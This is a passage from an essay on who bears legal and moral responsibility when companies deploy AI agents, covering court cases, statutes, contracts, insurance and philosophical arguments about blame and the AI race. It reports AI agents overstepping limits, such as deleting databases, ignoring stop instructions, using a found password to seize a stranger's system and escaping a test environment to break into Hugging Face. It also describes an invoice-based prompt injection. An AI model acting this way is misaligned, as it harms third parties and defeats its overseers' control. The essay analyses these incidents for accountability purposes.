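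The doctrine fits better when the unfit user is a person. A company might give a powerful agent to an employee who has never been shown how to restrict it. Or a product builder might sell one to customers it knows can't judge what the agent can delete, in which case the seller would be liable. Replit marketed its agent to people with no coding skills, so someone harmed by a customer's app could at least try this argument against Replit.

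For an ordinary buyer, entrustment is more useful as an analogy within a negligence claim. The analogy focuses on what the buyer knew about the agent's reliability when handing over the credentials. A buyer who had seen the agent ignore instructions during a test run would be in a worse position than one whose agent had behaved well for a year.

### Moffatt, Mobley and a California statute

The best-known decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that it was possible to claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which Air Canada's policy didn't allow. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded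 about C$650 in damages.

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its own carelessness with the chatbot on its website, without treating the software as a person or an employee. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a tool that sends payments, although the decision doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley is suing a company that supplies personnel software to employers. He says Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group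 of applicants.

The two rulings show that a product builder can share liability when its customers delegate a decision to it, but neither decided whether the software discriminated. The employers still have their own duties under discrimination law after delegating the decision.

California has also passed AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, which covers the lab, the product builder and the buyer. None of them may argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct didn't cause it, or that someone else was more at fault.

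AB 316 therefore removes a defense without creating a new duty. It would not bar Amazon's statement about Kiro, because Amazon blamed an engineer's access and never claimed that the agent had acted alone. The statute also does little to settle how the three companies divide a loss. Under a separate California rule, any defendant at fault may have to pay all of a victim's economic loss and then try to recover shares from the others. If the buyer is a small firm with no money, the lab could end up paying most of the loss.

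### European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act gives buyers direct duties, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. The buyer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Most companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

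These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Matching and paying suppliers' invoices isn't a listed use. But a company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may become a provider under the Act, with much heavier duties. The task a buyer gives an agent can therefore affect the buyer's duties more than the permissions it grants.

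The AI Act doesn't give victims a claim for damages. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. That leaves national law and the new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A company that makes a defective component, which could include the model inside an agent, can be liable too. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after sale. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the victim.

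A buyer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control. Connecting an agent to a mailbox, as the maker intended, probably doesn't count. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or lost data that they didn't use professionally. A family whose photos an agent deleted might get some compensation, but PocketOS and the rental firms would get nothing under this law. For the office work most buyers want done, the directive will change less than its publicity suggests.

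### Bills in Congress

A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, and it wouldn't override stronger state laws. Its supporters are still discussing the wording.

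If Congress passed the bill, someone harmed by a buyer's agent would have a clearer claim against the lab. That would help most where the buyer can't pay. It would also raise the problem of an agent doing something the lab didn't intend but that was entirely predictable from the permissions the buyer had granted. Unless the lab could recover part of the loss from the buyer, the buyer would have less reason to be careful than it has now.

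Another proposal would reach buyers directly by extending the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that laws of this kind are poorly suited to agents for that reason. A company whose agent enters another firm's server may not have intended it to. Vogel writes that Senators Hawley and Murphy want to extend the law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. An operator is reckless, broadly, if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it, so a written warning about an agent's permissions could become important evidence.

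### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors about legal risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the company expects possible claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn. These could arise from a model's output, an autonomous agent or the way customers use the technology. The last category would include harm from an agent the customer configured, so Anthropic doesn't assume that a customer's choice of permissions would protect it.

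Anthropic also warns investors that nobody has settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. This matters because in American law a victim usually has to prove that a service provider failed to take reasonable care, whereas the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes tools designed to keep deep access to customers' systems and run on their own for days at a time. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that Anthropic said its contractual caps on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about what agents do. Anthropic also couldn't say when an agent's action legally binds whoever deployed it.

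Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company can't escape an order merely because nobody looked at it before the agent placed it. The law is less clear when the agent buys something its owner told it not to buy.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, so the presence of a warning means little by itself. The passage about caps is more informative than most, because Anthropic wrote those contracts and would benefit if customers believed the contracts had no loopholes.

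### Ferguson and the innocent user

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to talk of agents that "break loose". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him comparing an agent to a hammer: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson said that in many cases where AI companies claimed to have lost control, the audit trails showed that somebody had told the agent to do what it did.

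This is simple to apply when a person orders an attack, but harder in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and an early model kept working on a task it couldn't complete. The model found a stored password and used it to take control of a stranger's system, as Almazora describes. People had told the model to finish the task, but not to take over that system.

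Ferguson acknowledged that tools can behave unexpectedly. According to the Free Press Journal, he asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result they couldn't foresee. He didn't answer the question or say whether a company that had granted needlessly wide access would count as innocent.

Ferguson's record gives some idea of how he might answer. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recalls that he dissented in 2024 when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would break the law. By the same standard, a buyer might escape liability for an accident that surprised the whole industry, but not for one its own security staff had warned about.

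Brinsa also points out that the Austin remarks aren't law, since no court or rule backs them. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group METR, and Anthropic has disclosed a compulsory demand for documents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. These actions concern labs and model testers, so they reveal little about how regulators would treat a buyer.

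Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need logs that can't be altered, showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would protect a careful buyer, but a victim's lawyer could use them as evidence against a careless one. A buyer who expects to be at fault may therefore prefer not to keep them.

### What agent contracts say

A contract between a buyer and a seller can settle which of them bears a loss, but it doesn't bind third parties. If an agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier can still sue the lab, whatever the lab's contract with the buyer says.

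Under standard contracts, buyers bear most of their own losses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms*, a third-party analysis of the terms for companies that build on Claude, finds that Anthropic accepts no liability for errors in automated actions.

OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 capped its total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also required customers to cover certain claims against OpenAI arising from applications the customers had built. A company that builds its own agent with OpenAI's models could therefore have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

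Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, has long used a similar 12-month cap in its main contract. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200 a month for an agent could recover at most $2,400, which is less than half of one percent of the $500,000 loss in the earlier example. A bank that spends millions can negotiate a higher cap, but a company the size of PocketOS generally has to accept the contract as written.

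Many American states won't enforce a cap on a company's liability for gross negligence or deliberate harm, which may be part of what Anthropic had in mind. Contracts can also leave out who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The vendors' contracts in Vogel's simulated crisis did, so the companies would have had to argue about it afterwards.

Sellers' instructions may matter as much as their liability caps. Anthropic tells financial advisers who use Claude that recommendations and client messages remain subject to human review. If an adviser let the agent send them unread, Anthropic's lawyers would cite that instruction against the adviser, and the client's lawyers quite possibly would too.

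### Whether insurance covers it

Some insurers now exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. Berkley's draft exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes would rule out almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

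These exclusions are optional, and no public count exists of how many policies contain them, so they don't show that most buyers are uninsured. Many policies also had gaps before agents became a concern. A general liability policy covers injury and damage to physical property, and under the standard wording, electronic data doesn't count as property. A cyber policy may cover a hacker's break-in but not a deletion by the company's own agent using a valid password, unless the policy also covers system failures.

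In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling specialist policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer has to estimate how likely that is before it can set a price, so it has a reason to ask what permissions the system has. Blycha and colleagues worry that companies might stop using agents altogether if a rule made deployers pay for every loss and left them no practical way to insure against it.

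### What this does to a buyer's incentive to limit access

In the cost model, a buyer who bore a tenth of the losses didn't narrow its agent's access when doing so cost $10 per action. Negligence law can change that decision. Suppose all the losses fall on outsiders, and a court would treat a buyer who narrows access as careful. The buyer can spend $10 per action to narrow access and owe nothing, or leave access broad and risk paying for $50 of expected loss per action.

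The threat works only if victims have a reasonable chance of finding the buyer, suing and winning. If they recover one loss in ten, wide access costs the buyer $5 in damages per action, which is still cheaper than narrowing it. Narrowing access saves the buyer money only if victims recover more than one loss in five, or more than one in 25 if narrowing costs $2. Missing logs, the rule against claims for purely financial losses and the cost of hiring a lawyer all lower the chance of recovery, while AB 316 raises it slightly.

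Contract caps have the opposite effect on a buyer's own property. Since the seller will refund only a year's fees, a company that understands its contract has a strong reason to keep the agent away from its live database. Crane had three months of his customers' bookings at stake. A buyer can most easily ignore losses that fall on third parties.

A rule that made buyers pay for every accident, even when they had been careful, would also affect how much they use agents. The careful buyer in the earlier example gained $2 from an action that cost other people $5. Under this rule, the buyer would lose $3 on that action, and so would leave the job to a person.

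Insurance could weaken or strengthen any of these incentives. A buyer with full cover at a flat price gains little by restricting an agent's access. A buyer whose policy excludes AI has a strong reason to restrict it, if the buyer has assets to lose, because it would bear any losses itself. The most useful policy would cost less if the agent could pay only known suppliers, up to a daily limit. A finance director who ignored a security team's request for that limit might well agree to it in return for a lower premium.

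## Whether buyers are to blame for accidents

A buyer can deserve blame for an accident even when it owes nothing in law. Judges adopted the rule against claims for purely financial losses largely to limit lawsuits, and the rule has no bearing on whether a company was careless with other people's plans. Strict liability also sometimes requires a careful company to pay for harm it doesn't deserve blame for.

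### The argument against the buyer

The moral argument, like the test for unnecessary autonomy, applies to one permission or one unchecked step at a time. A buyer who grants an agent more access or autonomy than its task needs is to blame for the resulting harm if four premises hold:

- **Control:** the buyer decided what the agent could reach, or how long it could run unchecked.
- **Foresight:** the buyer knew, or should have known, that this kind of harm could follow.
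- **Alternative:** the buyer had a narrower option that would have done the job at a reasonable cost.
- **Consent:** the risk fell on people who had not agreed to it.

Control and foresight come from the ordinary conditions for blame. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) says philosophers widely agree that a person deserves blame for harm only if they can respond to moral reasons, caused the harm, and knew or should have known what they were doing. Many philosophers think a company can meet these conditions. Anyone who disagrees can read "the buyer" as the managers who made the decision.

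*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares AI agents to people who act for others, and suggests that users who delegate authority to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. As in negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact act need not be.

A buyer who had no option with narrower permissions was unlucky rather than careless, since the only way to avoid the risk was to give up the task. Whether others consented to the risk also matters, because a company that endangers only itself may be foolish but hasn't wronged anybody.

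Suppose a company lets its invoice-matching agent send email as well as read it, and a malicious invoice causes the agent to forward suppliers' bank details to a thief. The company is to blame because it chose the permission, security experts have warned about such attacks for years, read-only access would have been enough for the job, and nobody asked the suppliers whether they accepted the risk.

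### Why blame doesn't run out

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when an OpenClaw agent disabled its own email to protect a secret, but they leave the question open. Someone other than the owner had made the request. The owner had set no access controls, the framework's developers had given the agent unrestricted use of the command line, and the model's provider had trained a model that gave in to this sort of pressure. The question needs a single answer only if blaming one party more means blaming the others less.

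When a lab and a buyer share the duty to compensate a victim who lost $100,000, every dollar the lab pays is a dollar the buyer doesn't have to. But blame depends on what each party did, knew and could have done instead, so the lab's blame doesn't reduce the buyer's. If two guards each forget to lock one of a warehouse's two doors, and a thief could have used either, one guard's mistake doesn't make the other less careless.

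Blame is harder to assign when the harm required both failures. The agent at PocketOS could do its damage only because Crane had left a token in a file and Railway deleted storage without a delay. It is reasonable to say that each contributed only part of the cause. But Crane's part would be the same size if the missing delay had been a software fault for which nobody was to blame, so Railway's guilt doesn't limit his.

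*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated the human user as less responsible when the story included a developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Blame can even shift to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, one of them about lost data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault in the same cases again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim.

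### The case against labs and product builders

Labs and product builders know far more than their customers about how agents fail. They run the tests, receive the complaints and choose the default settings, and one change they make can protect every customer. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, trace the blame for harms from autonomous machines to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators, and do not include buyers. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that a company that markets a system as autonomous implicitly promises that it can run safely without sustained oversight. A customer who then runs it without that oversight is relying on what the seller implied.

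Crane makes this case by pointing to the guardrails that Cursor advertised and to earlier failures. He writes that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. If Crane's account is right, Cursor knew that its safeguards could fail and kept advertising them.

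This is a good argument that Cursor is to blame, but it doesn't clear Cursor's customers. The failures Crane lists were public, so a careful customer might have known about them too, though Crane doesn't say whether he had heard of them before his own accident. Sellers also know little about what a particular customer keeps in its files. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a duty to keep an agent's risk to other people morally acceptable, and they apply it to both the agent's design and the circumstances in which it acts. A buyer who connects an agent to a bank account sets those circumstances.

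Burgess (2026) goes to the other extreme, arguing in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility passes to whoever receives a service, because they can refuse it. The argument uses promise theory, which models systems of independent parts, none of which can make a promise on another's behalf. On this view, the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for relying on the whole chain of services. Burgess allows that negligence can change how responsibility is divided.

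The freedom to refuse does little to help a buyer who doesn't know what it is accepting. Crane accepted a token for managing web domains that could also delete storage. How much blame a buyer deserves should therefore depend on what it knew or could easily have found out. A bank's security team could have found out far more than a first-time user of Replit.

### Acts that nobody foresaw

Perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. A machine that learns can do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on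 the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this to AI agents, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. The PocketOS accident seems to fit, since it would have been hard to predict that the agent would use a token from an unrelated file.

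A buyer can deserve blame for choosing to deploy an unpredictable agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare this to drunk driving, where the driver may have had little control at the moment of the crash but could have chosen not to drive. A company can't predict every action its agent will take, but it can know this in advance and limit the agent's access.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives an extreme example. In July 2026, an agent escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. But OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on a barrier that failed.

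Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling a risky machine without a proper warning, but adds that it may have had no safer machine to sell. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no specialist is available to check its diagnoses. Few buyers of office agents lack a safer option. An agent can match invoices without permission to pay them, and the company usually has an employee who can do that.

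Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. So blame can't be fitting when nobody can be blamed. The argument depends heavily on what "fitting" means, and a victim who finds nobody to blame may still feel that something is missing.

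Their more useful point is that some accidents are nobody's fault. A careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes doesn't deserve blame. The same is true of a buyer whose agent had only the access it needed and caused harm that nobody expected. That buyer may still owe the victims an explanation and some help.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about misplaced control. With AI agents, the knowledge gap is often real. If a company's logs don't show which permission its agent used, outsiders can't tell whose decision mattered. But the company usually decides how much to log, so it can be to blame for that gap too.

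### The person nearest the accident

People determined to blame someone for an accident may blame the wrong person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system often absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and the newspapers blamed human error. But no gauge in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and somebody had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

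In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber probably wasn't at fault but that the backup driver might face charges. The car's built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they didn't work while Uber's own software was driving.

Companies can set up the same arrangement around an AI agent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse whose job is now to check a medical chatbot, and who is blamed for missing a dangerous recommendation. A clerk who must approve an agent's payments all day is in a similar position, because reviewers miss more problems as they get more approval requests.

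Elish's warning is a much stronger reason not to blame the clerk than not to blame the clerk's employer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that organisations should assign responsibility to people who have both room to make decisions and something to lose. People in a crumple zone have only something to lose. A company that chose the agent, its permissions and the clerk's workload had plenty of room to decide.

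Amazon blamed "user error" in its statement about Kiro. This protects a product that Amazon sells and suggests that an engineer was responsible, but the access controls at fault were Amazon's own.

A small buyer can also take blame that belongs partly to others. Crane was the person closest to the PocketOS accident, but Railway designed the tokens and decided where to keep the backups. Blaming Crane alone would deflect criticism from Railway's design.

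### Verdicts on the three buyers

| | Lemkin (Replit) | Amazon (Kiro) | Crane (PocketOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Little, since Replit combined the test and live databases | Full | Partial, since he stored the token but couldn't limit what it could do |
| Foresight | He could expect disobedience, but didn't know about the shared database | Yes | He could expect this kind of harm, but didn't know what the token could do |
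| Alternative | Invented records | A narrower role | A token out of the agent's reach and a copy of the data elsewhere |
| Risk to people who hadn't agreed | Slight | Moderate | Serious |
| Verdict | Hardly to blame | To blame, for a small harm | Partly to blame |

Lemkin could have switched to invented records once he had to repeat his warnings to the agent. But he was testing a product sold to non-programmers, he tried to restrain the agent in the only way he knew, and what he lost was mostly his own time. A professional developer who did the same with a hospital's records would deserve far more blame.

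All four premises probably hold for Amazon. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, so it understood what one engineer with broad permissions could do. Amazon also makes coding agents, so it can't claim not to know how they behave. Its customers had chosen AWS, but nobody had asked them whether an agent should be able to delete part of it. It is not entirely clear what the task required. The engineer's blame depends on whether they knew how broad the role's permissions were, which neither side has said.

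Crane is the hardest to judge. He didn't knowingly grant the access that led to the damage, but he left a live credential where an agent could read it, and by April 2026 it was publicly known that coding agents sometimes deleted databases.

Crane's more serious failure was keeping no recent copy of his customers' bookings outside Railway, even though some of them couldn't run their businesses without PocketOS. This had little to do with AI, since an employee's mistake or a failed disk could have done the same damage. He deserves some blame for how he looked after other people's data, and much less for letting an agent work unsupervised. Railway deserves more blame than he does, because it knew what its tokens could do.

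### Excuses

Someone who offers an excuse concedes that an act was wrong but denies that the person who did it deserves blame. A justification shows that the act was right because a more important obligation required it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their mother needs urgent care. Most of the defenses buyers offer are excuses at best.

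Buyers may say that no narrower setting was available. This is a strong excuse if the buyer didn't know about the risk and couldn't easily have found out. It is weaker if the buyer knew, because a company can still keep the agent away from live data or wait for a better product. Some buyers can't use this excuse, such as the companies in EMA's survey that rarely or never reviewed their agents' broad access, because a missing feature doesn't prevent a review.

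**"Management told staff to use the tool."** This can excuse an employee, but the blame then moves to the managers. An engineer who had to use Kiro every week could still choose how closely to supervise it, so the order excuses using Kiro but not supervising it carelessly. If Amazon's usage target had left engineers no time to check the agent's work, most of the blame would belong to whoever set the target. An engineer who quietly turns off approval prompts against company policy has a much weaker excuse.

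**"Our competitors did the same."** Common practice can be evidence that a danger was hard to see or expensive to avoid, but it doesn't show that it was acceptable to impose the danger on others. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence test, found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, even though tugboats did not yet generally carry them. Competition is a better excuse when caution would put a company out of business. But a buyer can't blame competition for leaving its agent's access broad if narrowing it would have saved money, as in the cheaper version of the earlier cost example.

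The excuse that human approval would not have helped is often true. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, so removing a tired reviewer may make little difference to the outcome. But this excuses only the missing approval, not the agent's access. A company that knows its reviewers miss most dangerous actions has an even stronger reason to limit what the agent can do. Even if Amazon could show that a second person would have approved Kiro's deletion, it would still have to explain the engineer's access role.

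### Whose data is at risk

A firm that gives an agent broad permissions over its own prototype risks its own time and money. Its shareholders may complain, but outsiders have no grievance. The firm needs a better reason to give the same agent access to its customers' records, because customers would bear losses they didn't choose and gain little from the hours the firm saves.

Most companies hold data that also matters to others. An invoice folder contains suppliers' bank details, and even Lemkin's trial app held records on other people. A buyer who plans to risk "only our own data" should check whether it includes other people's information.

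Business customers can agree to a risk if somebody explains it. PocketOS could have told the rental firms that a coding agent worked on its systems and that it had no recent independent backup, and some might have accepted the risk for a lower price. Crane criticized Cursor and Railway because the harm reached people who "had no idea any of it was possible", but his own customers could make the same complaint about him.

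The drivers at the rental counter could not realistically have consented to the risk. Companies impose small risks on strangers all the time, and a rule against all of them would forbid delivery vans. But the drivers could fairly expect PocketOS to keep the risk low. DeBardeleben argues that the more an agent can change, and the harder those changes are to undo, the stronger the case for trusting it must be.

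## Whether buyers share responsibility for the race

A company can be accused of contributing to the race between AI labs even if its agents never cause an accident. Its payments fund the labs, and the labs learn what sells from what it buys. If they respond by releasing more autonomous systems sooner, they have less time to learn how to control those systems. Everyone bears that risk, including people who have never used an agent.

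A buyer shares responsibility for the race only if faster progress towards autonomous systems is dangerous and the buyer contributes to it in a blameworthy way. Past releases give some evidence that buyers contribute. OpenClaw's popularity seems to have led companies to release agents sooner, though labs also kept building agents when few people wanted them.

### The case that the race is dangerous

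*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people rises as they give AI systems more control. It sorts these systems into five levels, from those where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those where the model writes new code and runs it. It compares the benefits and risks at each level for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

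Mitchell and colleagues find that more autonomy can make people either more or less efficient, but that it mainly adds risk to safety and security. Below full autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in a way the developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems over which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and recognised the error.

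"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is less clear about the products companies buy today. Its text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", which may describe few products. Its table of levels includes any agent that writes and runs new code, which covers nearly every coding agent on sale, even those confined to a sandbox. The paper draws on published research and marketing and does not count accidents. Some of the harm it describes comes from access, as when an agent connected to a bank account drains it, and a spending cap would limit that harm. The paper's example of a false missile alarm is a good reason to keep a person in charge of decisions that nobody can undo, but a much weaker reason to have someone watch an agent sort invoices.

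In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could slowly and permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI, then let AI make more of the decisions. AI also produces more of what people read and watch. Governments have less reason to look after citizens once they no longer depend on citizens' work. Each change makes the others harder to resist. If they are right, buyers contribute to the danger directly when they replace people with agents, as well as by funding it.

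*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives several replies to the worry that everyone could gradually lose power to AI that does what its developers intend. People would still own companies after their wages disappeared, and governments could tax any income that went to AI. Handing decisions to AI that reliably served human interests might improve them, since people are often selfish and incompetent. A slow problem would also leave time to respond. The post considers it about ten times more likely that a few people will gain extreme power, or that badly aligned AI will cause a catastrophe. People who find the gradual scenario plausible answer that ownership and taxes both depend on the state, which would have less reason to protect ordinary people just as they came to rely on it more.

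Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows a process down, such as protest and political conflict. Jedlička borrows an image from a book on the history of weapons: technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. People who want to use a technology may also pay others to develop it. Jedlička's objection makes disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't help the buyers' defence, because if people can refuse a technology, the companies that pay for it are making a choice.

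Together, the two arguments make it reasonable to count a rushed release as a harm to other people, though the size of that harm is unknown. Neither argument shows that a faster race will end in catastrophe.

### Kagan's threshold argument

A buyer can accept all this and still point out that no lab changes its plans over one contract. Philosophers have debated the same excuse in the cases of voting, pollution and eating meat.

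In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues on behalf of consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, that a single purchase can matter even if it probably changes nothing. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect, but every 25th one triggers an order for another crate. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, which on average is the same as causing one. Kagan adds that whether a purchase actually made a difference depends on the day's total. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away, but if 67 people do, none of them could.

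Suppose that every 1,000 contracts for a highly autonomous agent lead a lab to bring one release forward by a month, and that the lost month of testing does $2 million of harm, after subtracting what people gain from having the agent sooner. A single contract will almost certainly do no harm, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the earlier release. Its expected harm is therefore $2,000, which is also each buyer's share if the 1,000 buyers split the harm equally. If the buyer gains only $500 by choosing this agent over a more restricted one, the purchase does $1,500 more harm than good on average.

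A buyer might reply that a lab speeds up gradually, so each contract moves the release by only about 43 minutes, which is too little to harm anyone. Kagan considers a similar defence involving a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel. But if no switch changed how the victim felt, the victim would still report no pain with all 1,000 switched on. So at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel. Similarly, if a month of testing would uncover a dangerous flaw, the testers must find it during some particular 43 minutes.

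### Budolfson's reply

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks Kagan is wrong about the chance that one purchase changes production. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts can be almost certain that one more sale won't cross that threshold. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is therefore close to zero, far below the one extra T-shirt that Kagan's reasoning would predict. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also have slack at every stage. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable.

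A lab may set a launch date months ahead to suit a conference or a supply of chips, and a few contracts more or less won't change it. Suppose a buyer has good reason to think there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that its own contract will change the date.

| Chance that one contract moves the release | Expected harm to others | Buyer's $500 gain minus that harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,500 |
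| 1 in 4,000 | $500 | $0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 | $480 |

The same purchase is now easy to defend. But both chances can apply to the same lab only if buyers know something about how close it is to the next trigger. If every thousandth contract triggers a change and nobody knows the count, each buyer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering one. The chance falls to 1 in 100,000 for a buyer who can tell that the lab is far from the next trigger, and it must then be higher for buyers who sign when the lab is close. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 for every buyer, it would take about 100,000 contracts to bring a release forward, and each buyer's equal share of the harm would be only $20.

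*When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) adds that slack that removes one buyer's reason to hold back may also remove a group's. If a lab would change its plans only after losing 5,000 contracts, 300 firms that hold back together achieve no more than one firm would alone.

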